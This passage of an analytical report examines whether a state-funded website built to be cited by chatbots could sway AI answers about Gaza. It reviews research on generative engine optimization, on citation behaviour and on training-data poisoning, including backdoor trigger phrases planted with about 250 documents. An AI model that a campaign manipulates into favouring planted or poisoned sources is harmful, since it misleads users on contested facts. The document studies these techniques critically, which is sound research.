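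The two audiences are also hard to separate. Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its search results, so a page that ranks well may be used in an AI answer whether or not its author intended it. Ahrefs, which sells search-optimization tools, found that 88% of the pages ChatGPT cites come from its general search results. Anyone trying to reach ChatGPT would therefore have to do ordinary search optimization first, and the resulting site would look much like the Hanover Institute's.

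Some of the evidence is much harder to explain without an AI audience, especially the choice of Res. Thousands of companies can build a plain website with a research section, but few are run by someone whose business is getting pages cited by chatbots. Piro might have picked Res because it was quick and cheap, but Piro was selling the same kind of service that summer, so it would have known what Res was for. The labels after each citation and the repeated, self-contained passages also suggest an AI audience, though less clearly, and llms.txt and the volume of reports add a little more evidence. A lobbying campaign aimed at people would rarely release 73 long reports in two days, since each one takes attention from the others, while a retrieval system can pick out a single report and ignore the rest.

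The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that Piro and Res wanted chatbots to cite the reports. They probably also wanted human readers and good search rankings, and the newsletter box suggests that somebody hoped for a regular audience.

It is less clear whether Israeli officials asked for this method. They knew about it, because they were already paying Parscale to use it, and Havas may have recommended Piro for that reason. But Piro could also have received a vague order for factual content and filled it with its newest product. Rosenberg's statement to Politico about putting facts "into the public record" fits both versions, because the phrase is ordinary but Piro's sales page also uses "the record" to mean the material that AI models read.

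## Experiments on whether such techniques work

Much of the advice that the Hanover reports follow goes back to one experiment, which RebelMouse's page calls the "Princeton-led study". The paper, *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), coined the term "generative engine optimization" and reported that simple edits could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Other researchers have since tested such edits with different questions and measures, and on live chatbots, often with much weaker results.

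### The paper that named GEO

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions, including real Google and Bing searches, essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, and debate topics, and kept 1,000 for the final test. For each question, they gave the text of the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, which wrote an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it, and generated the answer again. They tested nine kinds of edit, including adding statistics, adding quotations, citing sources, simplifying the language, taking a more authoritative tone and stuffing the page with keywords from the question.

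Their main measure of visibility counts the words in the sentences that cite a page. It gives later sentences less weight, on the assumption that people read the beginning of an answer most carefully. The score of a source *c* in an answer *r* is

Imp(*c*, *r*) = Σ |*s*| · e^(−pos(*s*)/*N*) / Σ |*s*|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite *c*, and the lower sum covers all the sentences in the answer. |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(*s*) is its position and *N* is the number of sentences. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

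Suppose an answer has three sentences of 20 words each. The first cites a court, the second a newspaper and the third a Hanover report. Their weights are 0.72, 0.51 and 0.37, so after rescaling the court gets 45%, the newspaper 32% and the report 23%. If the model moves the Hanover sentence to the front, the report's share nearly doubles to 45%, although the answer contains the same words. If the sentence stays last but grows to 40 words, the share rises to 37%. Neither increase indicates whether the answer has become more favourable to Israel.

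In the experiment, an unedited page scored 19.3%, close to the 20% that each of five equal sources would get. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the well-known "40%" figure. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2% and citing sources to 24.6%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. Statistics worked best on questions about law and government, on debates and on matters of opinion, which are roughly the Hanover Institute's subjects.

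These gains apply only to a page that the model has already received. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) stresses that the gains don't show whether a search would find the page. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity, where quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. But according to Martinez, Aggarwal's team uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either.

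The paper presents its results as encouraging for small websites. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% and the top one lost 30%. But a page that ranks fifth on Google has already outranked almost every other page on its subject, which a week-old site usually hasn't done.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) criticizes the GEO paper for giving no confidence intervals, and finds that intervals 5 to 7 percentage points wide are common when measuring a site's share of citations in OpenAI's search. The 7.9-point gain from adding quotations is an average over 1,000 questions, so within the experiment it is probably not due to chance. A client who saw the same gain on a few dozen live questions would have much less reason to believe it.

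### The same edits with other questions and rival pages

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits, and two new ones, on three kinds of product search and three kinds of question (general web, news and debate). It measured how many places earlier a model cited the page after the edit. With GPT-4o mini, only three of the 54 combinations of edit and subject produced a statistically significant improvement, all for product searches, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did.

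The debate questions are the closest to the Hanover Institute's subject, and on these the two experiments disagree most:

| Change to the page | Share of the answer in the test by Aggarwal and colleagues (unedited: 19.3%) | Places gained on debate questions in the test by Puerto and colleagues (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | −0.19 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | −0.80 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +0.32 |
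| Cite sources | 24.6% | −0.15 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +0.04 |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +0.01 |
| Put the page first in the model's input | not tested | +1.54 |

Adding statistics moved a page down 0.8 places, and by about the same amount with Haiku. Puerto and colleagues tested only for improvements, but with 142 debate questions and the spread they report, the drop is more than five standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be chance. Both results could still be right, because they measure different things. A model might take more words from a page full of numbers but cite it later than a page that answers the question plainly.

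On debate questions, moving an unedited page to the top of the model's input had almost five times the effect of the best edit (last row). Search systems set that order before the model writes anything, and a publisher can influence it only indirectly.

For one of the new edits, the researchers borrowed an idea from llms.txt and put a short summary at the top of each page to guide the model. This helped in searches for retail products and video games, but on debate questions the gain of 0.15 places was not significant. The experiment didn't test llms.txt itself, because the model received the summary as part of the page and didn't have to fetch a separate file. The summary is more like the brief answer under each Hanover headline.

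Puerto and colleagues also let rival pages make the same edit in two product categories. The average gain shrank towards zero as more of the ten pages did so, since one page can move up only if another moves down. For the same reason, Israel's own campaigns may displace one another. IsraelFact, for example, may take a place from the Hanover Institute in an answer about the nation-state law.

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) reported a much larger experiment, with 252,000 trials on six models. In each trial, they gave a model two versions of a product review that differed in one respect and recorded which one it cited first. The models almost always chose the version that was on topic, the one listed first, or the one with a recent date when the other had an old one. Supporting claims with evidence helped in at least four of the six models, but the size of the effect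 varied widely. GPT-5.2 cited the version with evidence first about two times in three (an odds ratio of 2.09), while Kimi K2 did so about 98 times in 100 (an odds ratio of 46).

Breaking a dense text into organized sections had no consistent effect, and a neutral tone reliably beat a promotional one in only two or three of the models. The tidy layout and measured tone of the Hanover reports may therefore have helped little, although the result for tone may not carry over from promotional product reviews to angry articles about Gaza. The reports were all recent, which may have helped more, because many of the pages they competed with were older.

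### Which evidence persuades a model

People who work in GEO often say that models favour footnotes and statistics. Wan, Wallace and Klein tested a similar claim in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They used GPT-4 to write controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for real web pages on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer.

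The researchers edited the "yes" paragraphs and compared the results with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the text more objective had no effect or made it less convincing. Making it more relevant to the question worked much better. One successful edit only added a sentence at the start stating that the text was about the question, followed by the question itself.

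The Hanover Institute does almost the same with its question headlines and section headings. If Wan and colleagues are right, these influence a model's answer more than the long lists of sources or the "peer-reviewed" labels do. But the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, and each was given only two paragraphs, without a web address or publisher, and had to choose a side. A current chatbot can describe both sides and usually has information about where a page comes from.

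A follow-up, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), is less reassuring about repetition. It gave models groups of conflicting documents on 1,635 controversial questions and found that paraphrases of one argument could persuade a model more than independent support for the same conclusion. Models also favoured the evidence they saw first. Larger models were harder to persuade with any evidence. This is some protection if the chatbot uses a large model, but many companies use smaller ones for quick searches because they cost less.

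This is relevant to the institute's near-duplicate reports about starvation and about who the aggressor is, because a model that receives two of them together may give them more weight than it should.

The claim about footnotes and statistics is at best partly right. References and statistics sometimes get a page cited more prominently, but there is little evidence that they make a model adopt the page's conclusion. On debate questions, statistics may even make the page less prominent.

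### Reaching the model in the first place

Martinez breaks the probability that an answer cites a page into three factors:

P(cited) = P(the chatbot searches) × P(it retrieves the page, if it searches) × P(it cites the page, if it retrieves it)

The GEO paper and C-SEO Bench test only the last factor. An edit that raises that factor by 40% but lowers the second factor by 30% leaves the page slightly worse off, because 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98.

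Editing a page can make a search system less likely to find and cite it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a complete search system over 171,003 web pages, edited pages that the system had previously used, and ran the same searches again. According to Martinez's summary of the results, editing only the body text cut a page's presence among the first 20 results by about 9%, its presence in the top 10 after a second round of ranking by 16%, and its final citations by 6%. The system's first step matches words, so a rewrite that reads better can lose the words that people search for. Edits to titles, headings and page descriptions did better because the system scored those separately from the body text.

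In *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), Chen and Koudas provide the best evidence from working chatbots. They collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days, on US home internet and on specialist business software, then reran the questions in a way that revealed which pages ChatGPT's search had returned. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages for a typical question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first but 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Its search had returned all 22,315 pages it cited.

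Chen and Koudas also explain why so much GEO advice seems more effective than it is. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions got 18% more citations than pages without one. But popular websites use such blocks more often, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same website. The same happened with summary boxes, author boxes and special markup for search engines. Only a close match between the page and the questions people ask passed all their tests.

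That result only partly supports using questions as headlines. A matching title was associated with more citations from Gemini but not from ChatGPT, which first rewrites the user's question into about four new searches. A matching paragraph was associated with more citations from ChatGPT, by about 9.5% for a typical difference between pages. AirOps did find that ChatGPT cites pages with matching titles more often, perhaps because AirOps compared pages from different websites. On this evidence, the direct answers in the Hanover reports were more useful for reaching ChatGPT than the headlines that attracted so much attention.

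All the page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same site, while how often and how high its search ranked them explained 32%. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. This weakens the assumption that ordinary search optimization is the way to get pages into ChatGPT's search results, although about half of the pages came from websites that appear in Google's results. Chen and Koudas used a small OpenAI model through the API, and the consumer version of ChatGPT may search differently.

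For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published edited pages on a real website. They invented 80 brands and gave each six product pages with the same specifications, one in its original wording and five rewritten by different GEO methods. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to rank the six. When the pages had small random price differences, the one rewritten with a method called CORE came first for 76% of the brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance.

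CORE repeatedly revises the text and checks how a model ranks it. In this experiment, the final rounds used feedback from ChatGPT itself. Piro advertises a similar cycle of measuring and rewriting, so the result shows that such a service could work in principle. There is no sign that anyone tuned the Hanover reports this way, and nine days would have left little time for it.

Adding statistics did much worse. Those pages came first for only 10% of the brands on ChatGPT and 5% on Gemini, though on ChatGPT their average position was well above that of the original wording. A program that checked the descriptions found unsupported numbers in all 80. The instructions for that edit allow the rewriting model to use hypothetical data, so tests of "adding statistics" partly test the effect of invented ones, which limits what they show about pages that cite real studies.

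The results also depended heavily on the setup. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE won 83% of the time when the researchers shuffled the order of the links, but less than 30% of the time in each of two fixed orders. Claude, which received the text directly, ranked CORE last on average. In every case the researchers told the chatbot which pages or website to read, so the experiment did not test whether a chatbot would find them on its own.

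Very few studies test whether such techniques work. Martinez found no technique with a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether AI search engines discover a page by themselves. In the closest thing to a field trial in the survey, a website's owners optimized some pages and left others alone. Total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. The researchers estimated that optimization increased visits by a further factor of 1.8, but a stricter check couldn't rule out chance.

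### Which sources AI search engines prefer

A new institute also has to compete with better-known sources. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that reference works made up 27% of the sources in OpenAI's search, compared with about 10% in Google's. OpenAI's search cited Wikipedia for 49% of the questions and gave a median of three sources per answer. An encyclopedia and a news agency can therefore make up most of the sources in an answer, leaving little room for a think tank.

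Other researchers have found that AI search engines usually cite independent media more than companies' own pages. In *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), independent media made up 82% of the AI search results for questions about cars in the United States, against 45% on Google. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), independent sources made up 59% to 86% of what AI engines cited when users were comparing products. But in the home-internet answers that Chen and Koudas collected, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's.

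These results help explain why a client would want a site that looks independent, but they don't show that looking independent makes a search engine more likely to choose a site. The researchers, or a model they used, sorted sources into "brand" and "independent" after the search engine had chosen them. A search engine may tend to choose well-known publications with many links pointing to them, and a new institute wouldn't have those links however independent it looked.

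*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting statements attributed to different sources. Overall, the models favored governments over newspapers, newspapers over individuals, and popular sources over obscure ones. When an unknown institute contradicts a major newspaper, models should therefore tend to favor the newspaper. The preference for governments also suggests that a model that did see the label naming an Israeli government agency wouldn't necessarily discount a Hanover report, and might even give it more weight.

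AI authorship, though, doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to being cited. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimated that about 16% of the pages four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated.

### How much text it takes to change a trained model

People sometimes cite experiments on training data as evidence that a small website could sway a future model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers trained models of different sizes on ordinary text mixed with documents that contained a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. That number barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

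That is close to the combined output of the Hanover Institute and IsraelFact, but the comparison is misleading. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so no other text taught the model a different response to it, whereas the word "Gaza" appears in millions of documents by people who disagree with the institute. The model also had to learn only one link, between a phrase and nonsense. To spread an opinion about genocide, a model would have to give it in answer to thousands of differently worded questions, and keep it through the later training in which companies teach their models to treat political disputes even-handedly.

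*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) is more relevant because it tested an attack meant to change a model's beliefs, such as which of two products is better. The effect survived later training when the researchers had poisoned 0.1% of the training data. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 15 billion, about 20,000 times as much text as the Hanover Institute published in August. The later finding that attacks need a nearly constant number of documents, regardless of model size, suggests that a large model may require a smaller percentage. But nobody has shown that this finding holds for beliefs about topics that the rest of the training data covers extensively.

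Large amounts of political text can shift the opinions a model expresses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes research by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in the text that companies use for training. When they trained existing models further on it, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. But that further training concentrated on one kind of text, whereas a few reports would be scattered through trillions of words. State media also publish far more than Hanover does. The dataset behind *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* contains 118 million articles, almost a million for every Hanover report.

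Training on 124 reports is very unlikely to change how a future model answers the central questions about the war. The risk is greater where a report falls into a data void, and it would grow if other websites copied the reports in large numbers.

### What to expect of a new site on a contested subject

These experiments suggest that chatbots would cite a site like the Hanover Institute occasionally and unpredictably. On a broad question such as whether Israel is committing genocide, a chatbot's search will usually rank several better-known sources above the institute's reports. The models behind the chatbots also had no information about the institute when it launched. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's odds of citing a website were 1.6 times as high if its model already had information about the site, even when its search ranked the pages equally, so a new site starts at a disadvantage.

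Martinez describes a test with 112 start-ups that offers a rough comparison. ChatGPT recognized almost every product by name but mentioned one in only 3.3% of answers when the user asked about the category. Perplexity did so in 8.3%. In both this test and the Hanover Institute's case, something unfamiliar has to displace something well known, though recommending a product is different from citing a page.

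A reporter can find examples even at a rate that low. If a chatbot cites a site in 3% of its answers, someone who asks 30 questions has about a 60% chance of seeing it at least once. Repeating a question can also change the result, because ChatGPT writes new searches each time. Chen and Koudas found that the pages it cited for the same question in two runs on the same day overlapped by only 15%. Politico found Hanover citations within days of the launch, which would be expected whether the campaign was doing well or badly.

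The institute will probably do better on narrow questions that its reports answer almost word for word. In the specialist software market, where most vendors are obscure, Chen and Koudas found that a website's general authority made no difference to its citations, but a close match with users' questions still helped. A question like "Have Israeli heavy bombs wiped out entire families?" probably falls between that market and the genocide question, because good reporting on it exists but fewer pages address it in those words.

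None of these experiments measured how often chatbots cite the Hanover Institute. The live experiments were about internet providers, software and imaginary products, and chatbot companies may handle a war differently, for instance by favouring a list of trusted news sources. In the experiments on controversial questions, researchers supplied the documents by hand. No researcher has published otherwise identical reports on Gaza with and without the institute's techniques and then checked which ones chatbots found. Without such a test, even a high citation rate wouldn't show that the techniques were responsible, since it could result from the number of reports or the news coverage that linked to them.

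## Tests of what ChatGPT and other chatbots answered

Nobody has shown that the campaign changed what ChatGPT says about Gaza. ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the Hanover Institute in August, but no published test compares their answers with and without the site. Based on experiments with similar techniques, any effect was probably small and confined to narrow questions, but the tests on live chatbots are too limited to confirm or refute this.

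### The published tests

Only three news organizations appear to have published tests of whether chatbots cite the institute:

| Who | When (2026) | Chatbot | Question | Runs | Cited the institute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | By 14 August | ChatGPT | Neutral questions on Gaza, the Israeli army, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Not reported | Yes, repeatedly |
| Politico | By 14 August | Perplexity | Same subjects | Not reported | Yes, repeatedly |
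| The Jerusalem Post | 14 to 21 August | Perplexity | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Not reported | Yes, "relied heavily" on it |
| The Jerusalem Post | 14 to 21 August | Claude | Apparently the same | Not reported | No |
| The Jerusalem Post | 14 to 21 August | Gemini | Apparently the same | Not reported | No |
| The Jerusalem Post | 14 to 21 August | Grok | Apparently the same | Not reported | No, it used no sources |
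| Novara Media | By 21 August | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | "Similar questions" to Politico's | Not reported | No |

The only known cases of ChatGPT citing the Hanover Institute come from Politico's test. The fullest account of the test is NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), an explainer from a news site strongly hostile to Israel but careful on this point. It notes that Politico published no citation rate across many questions or sessions, so "repeatedly" could mean three times in five attempts or three times in a hundred. Novara Media credits the test to Piro, which would make it the contractor's own, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since every other account credits Politico.

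The Jerusalem Post's question is nearly identical to the title of a Hanover report, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?" The question is neutrally worded, but choosing it favours the institute. "The most moral army" is a slogan of Israeli leaders, and courts and UN agencies have little reason to address it in those words, so a page that does has fewer strong competitors. Perplexity's reliance on the institute for this question is weak evidence of what it would cite on genocide or starvation.

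Grok's result is even less informative because it gave no sources. Grok either didn't search or didn't show what it found, so the test can't establish whether its search would have returned a Hanover report.

The Post also doesn't reproduce Perplexity's answer, so "relied heavily" could mean several links or most of the text. A sentence with a link beside it may not have come from the linked page. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

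### After the exposure

The Post and Novara Media both ran their tests after Politico's story, which had changed the search conditions. News sites were now linking to the institute, which could raise its pages in search rankings. But many of the new articles quoted its headlines word for word, so they could also displace its pages in the results.

The AI companies may also have stepped in. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries on which Bing's AI summaries had failed a different test, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. If OpenAI or Perplexity treated the Hanover Institute similarly after reading Politico, Novara Media's result would be the first sign of it. But chance or a different choice of questions would explain the result just as well. No later test seems to be public, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still cites the site.

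None of the three outlets reported whether a chatbot told users that Israel's government had paid for the reports. In Drop Site News's tests of one of Parscale's websites, only some chatbots revealed the link to Israel. Since mid-August, any chatbot that searched for the institute's name could have found out who funds it. But a chatbot answering a question about starvation in Gaza would have to run that extra search unprompted.

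In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and included no caveat until the sixth paragraph of its answer. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but may come too late for many readers.

### How little one run shows

A chatbot's sources vary from run to run, so a missing citation may be down to luck. Suppose a chatbot cites the institute in a share *p* of its answers to a question. The chance of seeing no citation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that *n* runs without a citation leave open at 95% confidence:

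*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, none with a citation | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the Post asked Claude its question only once, the result is almost no evidence of how often Claude cites the institute. Claude could cite it in nine answers out of ten and still have left it out of that one. Twenty runs without a citation would put the rate below about 14%, but even a rate close to that would be a great success for a week-old website.

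A single positive result is just as weak as evidence. One citation in one run rules out only citation rates below 5%, and does so only if the reporter hadn't tried other questions first.

The Post's and Novara Media's results for Perplexity, one citation and one miss, don't contradict each other either. Even if both had asked the same question on the same day, their results would differ half the time if Perplexity cited the institute in 50% of its answers, and about a third of the time if it did so in 20%.

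Repeating a question twenty times in one afternoon helps less than the table implies, because all twenty runs use the same search index and the same version of the model. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who repeats its chatbot audits weeks or months later will probably get different results, for reasons that include timing, location, language and the user's subscription tier. A good estimate therefore needs runs on many days, from accounts with known settings.

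### What chatbots said before August

To tell whether the website changed the content of ChatGPT's answers, we need to compare them with answers from before it went online. If ChatGPT now stresses that no court has convicted Israel of genocide, it may have done the same in July. Citations of the institute don't require this comparison, because ChatGPT couldn't cite the institute before it had a website.

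Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel* describes a June 2026 study by Whitebox, an Israeli company that tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers. Whitebox asked ChatGPT the same questions from four countries. In the United States, ChatGPT discussed both Israel's security concerns and questions about civilian casualties, proportionality and international law. It emphasized self-defence in Israel, regional power balances in Turkey and human rights in Spain.

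An American user who got a cautious, legalistic answer in August was therefore getting much the same kind of answer as in June. The Hanover reports are also written in that style, so their influence is hard to detect by reading a few answers. But Ynet doesn't say how many questions or runs the study included. Whitebox also seems to have changed the language along with the location, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of location.

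In October and November 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish and strongly pro-Israel Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Israel and Hamas, Ukraine and Russia, and Taiwan and China. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), its report on the test, records which sources the chatbots used. Someone could repeat the questions now and compare the citations, using the questions on Ukraine and Taiwan as a rough control, but the models and the news also changed in the nine months between that test and the Hanover Institute's launch.

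*'Reliable' Al Jazeera Is Top Source*, an article in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, reports that Al Jazeera was one of the two top sources for ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, so these chatbots' answers already drew on state-funded material. Unlike the Hanover Institute, Al Jazeera has named reporters and a newsroom that covers the war, but users who see only its name in a citation don't learn who funds it either. The article also relies partly on chatbots' own lists of reliable sources, which are weak evidence because the sources a model lists as reliable may not be the ones it retrieves.

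The contractors may have the best baseline data. Res advertises a case study in which it published about 70 pieces in six weeks for a cybersecurity client. By its own measurements, the share of test questions for which chatbots cited the client rose from 14% to 75%. The figures are marketing, and NoonPost, which reports them, mentions no comparison group. But they suggest that Res, like Piro, offers to measure chatbot answers before and after a campaign.

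### The Anti-Defamation League's audit

The largest of these earlier tests was about bias, not sources. For *Generating Hate* (2025), the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organization that fights antisemitism and defends Israel, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It concluded that all four were biased against Jews and Israel.

ADL wrote 86 statements in six categories, including bias against Jews, bias against Israel, the war in Gaza, and conspiracy theories. Each model had to reply with a letter, from A for "strongly agree" to D for "strongly disagree". ADL collected 8,600 replies per model, or 34,400 in all, and converted them to scores from 1 to 4, with 4 as the least biased. It reversed the scale for statements where agreement was the unbiased answer. Some versions of the questions began by giving the user a Jewish, Arab or Anglo-American name, as in "My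 name is Tova".

Meta's Llama had the worst average score of the four models. OpenAI's GPT did worst on Israel, scoring lowest on 40% of the statements about bias against Israel and on half of those about the war. All four scored worse on statements about Israel than on statements about Jews.

The paired statements are the most convincing part of ADL's test. ADL asked whether the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then whether "the Jews" were. All the models except GPT did significantly worse on the second version. The two versions differ only in whom they accuse, so the format is unlikely to explain the gap.

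The average score was 3.57 without a name and 3.4 with one, between "somewhat disagree" and "strongly disagree". ADL treats any score below 4 as imperfect, so even a model that strongly disagreed 99 times and somewhat disagreed once would count as imperfect.

The wording is also ambiguous, because ADL asked for "the most likely answer" to each question, which a model could take as a request to predict what most people would answer. When the audit came out, Meta objected that people normally ask chatbots open questions instead of having them choose from a list, and Google objected that ADL had tested a developer version of Gemini.

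Refusals make the comparison on Israel especially unreliable. ADL left them out of the averages, so a model that refused 90 times and somewhat disagreed 10 times would get the same score as one that somewhat disagreed every time. Llama gave no usable answer 26% of the time and Gemini 1%, and refusals were most common on Israel and the war. ADL calls the study exploratory and acknowledges both this problem and its use of one scale for factual errors and prejudice.

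Some critics reject ADL as a judge of antisemitism because it counts much anti-Zionism as antisemitic. In 2024 the editors of the English Wikipedia rated ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. These objections are a reason to look closely at how ADL scored statements about Israel, but they don't affect the paired statements about 2001.

In January 2026, ADL published a broader test, an index of how well six chatbots recognize and counter antisemitic, anti-Zionist and extremist material. Claude ranked first and Grok last. The index measures how chatbots respond to hostile material, so its scores can't be compared with those from 2025.

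Neither audit provides a baseline for August, because one-letter replies contain no sources and no choice of emphasis, both of which a Hanover report could change. The 2025 audit may help explain the motive, since someone who accepts its findings could see the campaign as correcting a bias. One Hanover Institute report is about bias in chatbots.

### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test would have to measure how often a chatbot uses the institute's reports and how much they change its answers when it does. Multiplying the two gives the overall effect. For example, if 5% of answers use Hanover material, and those answers are 50 percentage points more likely to have a certain slant because of it, the share of all answers with that slant rises by 2.5 points.

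The researchers would fix the list of questions before collecting any answers. Some questions would match Hanover headlines, and people who had never seen the site would write others on the same subjects. The researchers could follow NPR and NewsGuard, which tested chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions for each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For Gaza, the researchers would need leading questions in both directions, such as "Why is Israel starving Gaza?" and "Why do people falsely accuse Israel of starving Gaza?"

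Asking four chatbots 60 questions, 20 times each, would produce 4,800 answers per round. Each run needs a new session with the memory feature off, and the researchers should spread the runs over several weeks. projectosint recommends saving the question, date, model, full answer and links before doing anything else. The runs should use the ordinary app, because OpenAI told Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, that tests through its developer interface don't match what ChatGPT's users see.

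**Control topics.** Chatbots change for many reasons, so the researchers would also ask about accusations that the institute doesn't cover, such as genocide in Xinjiang, where no international court has ruled either. Suppose the share of answers that open by saying that no international court has ruled rose from 20% to 29% on Gaza and from 20% to 26% on Xinjiang. Of the 9-point rise on Gaza, 6 points would then be a general change in the chatbot, and only 3 could be due to the campaign. Those 3 might still reflect news from Gaza, so a second set of controls should cover Israeli subjects that the institute ignored.

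Two people would classify each answer separately, without knowing its date or sources. Someone else would first have to remove the links and replace the names of institutions, because a name like "Hanover" would reveal the source.

NPR coded each answer by whether it opened accurately, analysed the false premise and reached the right conclusion. This method works for a false story, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed its own monastery, but much of the slant in the Hanover reports comes from accurate statements. The institute's 12 August report on starvation, for example, summarises findings by Human Rights Watch, B'Tselem and Amnesty, then turns to the legal standard of intent and adds Israeli aid figures. Coders should therefore record specific points, such as whether an answer mentions the famine confirmed in August 2025, which period its aid figures cover, and whether it mentions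 the lack of a verdict before or after the UN commission's finding of genocide.

Comparing answers from before and after 6 August requires a large sample if few of them use the site. To detect a rise from 20% to 22.5% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 4,200 answers from each period. If they instead gave a model the same search results with and without the Hanover passage, they could detect a jump from 20% to 70% with about 20 answers in each group. They should replace the passage with the next-best search result rather than delete it, because a real search would have returned something else in its place.

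Most of this testing is still possible. Anthropic's search tool for developers can exclude a chosen website, so an outsider could compare Claude's answers with and without the institute's site, though not in the consumer app. OpenAI could run the same comparison inside ChatGPT.

Piro could run an even better experiment, though it has no obvious reason to publish the result. OpenAI uses one crawler for ChatGPT's search and another for training data, and website owners can block either one. If Piro hid a random half of the reports from the search crawler, any difference between the two halves would be due to the reports' availability.

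Nobody can recreate a full set of answers from before 6 August. OpenAI has them in its logs, and companies that track brands in AI answers may have some on Israel, but an independent researcher who starts now can only collect new ones.

### Failed, or already working?

Several writers have given a verdict without such a test. On 27 August, Ynet published Wullman's Hebrew article under a headline that translates as "the Israeli effort to influence ChatGPT failed". About three and a half hours later, Ynet's English site published Wullman's account with the opposite emphasis, reporting that critics say the strategy may shape chatbot answers.

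The Hebrew verdict relies on officials who admit that Israel has spent millions with unimpressive results so far. Officials have little reason to invent their own failure, so the admission deserves some weight. But the Hanover reports probably cost no more than $100,000, so "millions" must refer mostly to the wider campaign, including Parscale's contract. It was also too early, three weeks after the launch, to judge any effect on chatbots through their training data.

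Margaret DeReus, executive director of the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group, told 404 Media that Israeli propaganda "isn't working". DeReus was referring to American public opinion, which has grown more supportive of Palestinians. The remark could be true even if ChatGPT regularly cited the Hanover Institute.

CTech, however, saw a possible effect in Politico's citations. Alice Lee of NewsGuard gave Responsible Statecraft a reason to expect one: language models favour statistics and strong citations. Experiments that added statistics and citations to text only partly support this.

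These assessments mostly don't conflict, because they concern different outcomes. Those who are optimistic about the campaign's reach have evidence of citations, and those who call it a failure point to its results with the public, but neither group has measured the chatbots' answers.

### What the AI companies have said

No AI company appears to have commented publicly on the Hanover Institute. Several have described how they handle unreliable or state-backed sources, mostly in reply to NPR's questions about propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. In a mid-July test of that propaganda, chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

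- **OpenAI** pointed to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It tells them to rely on "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support.
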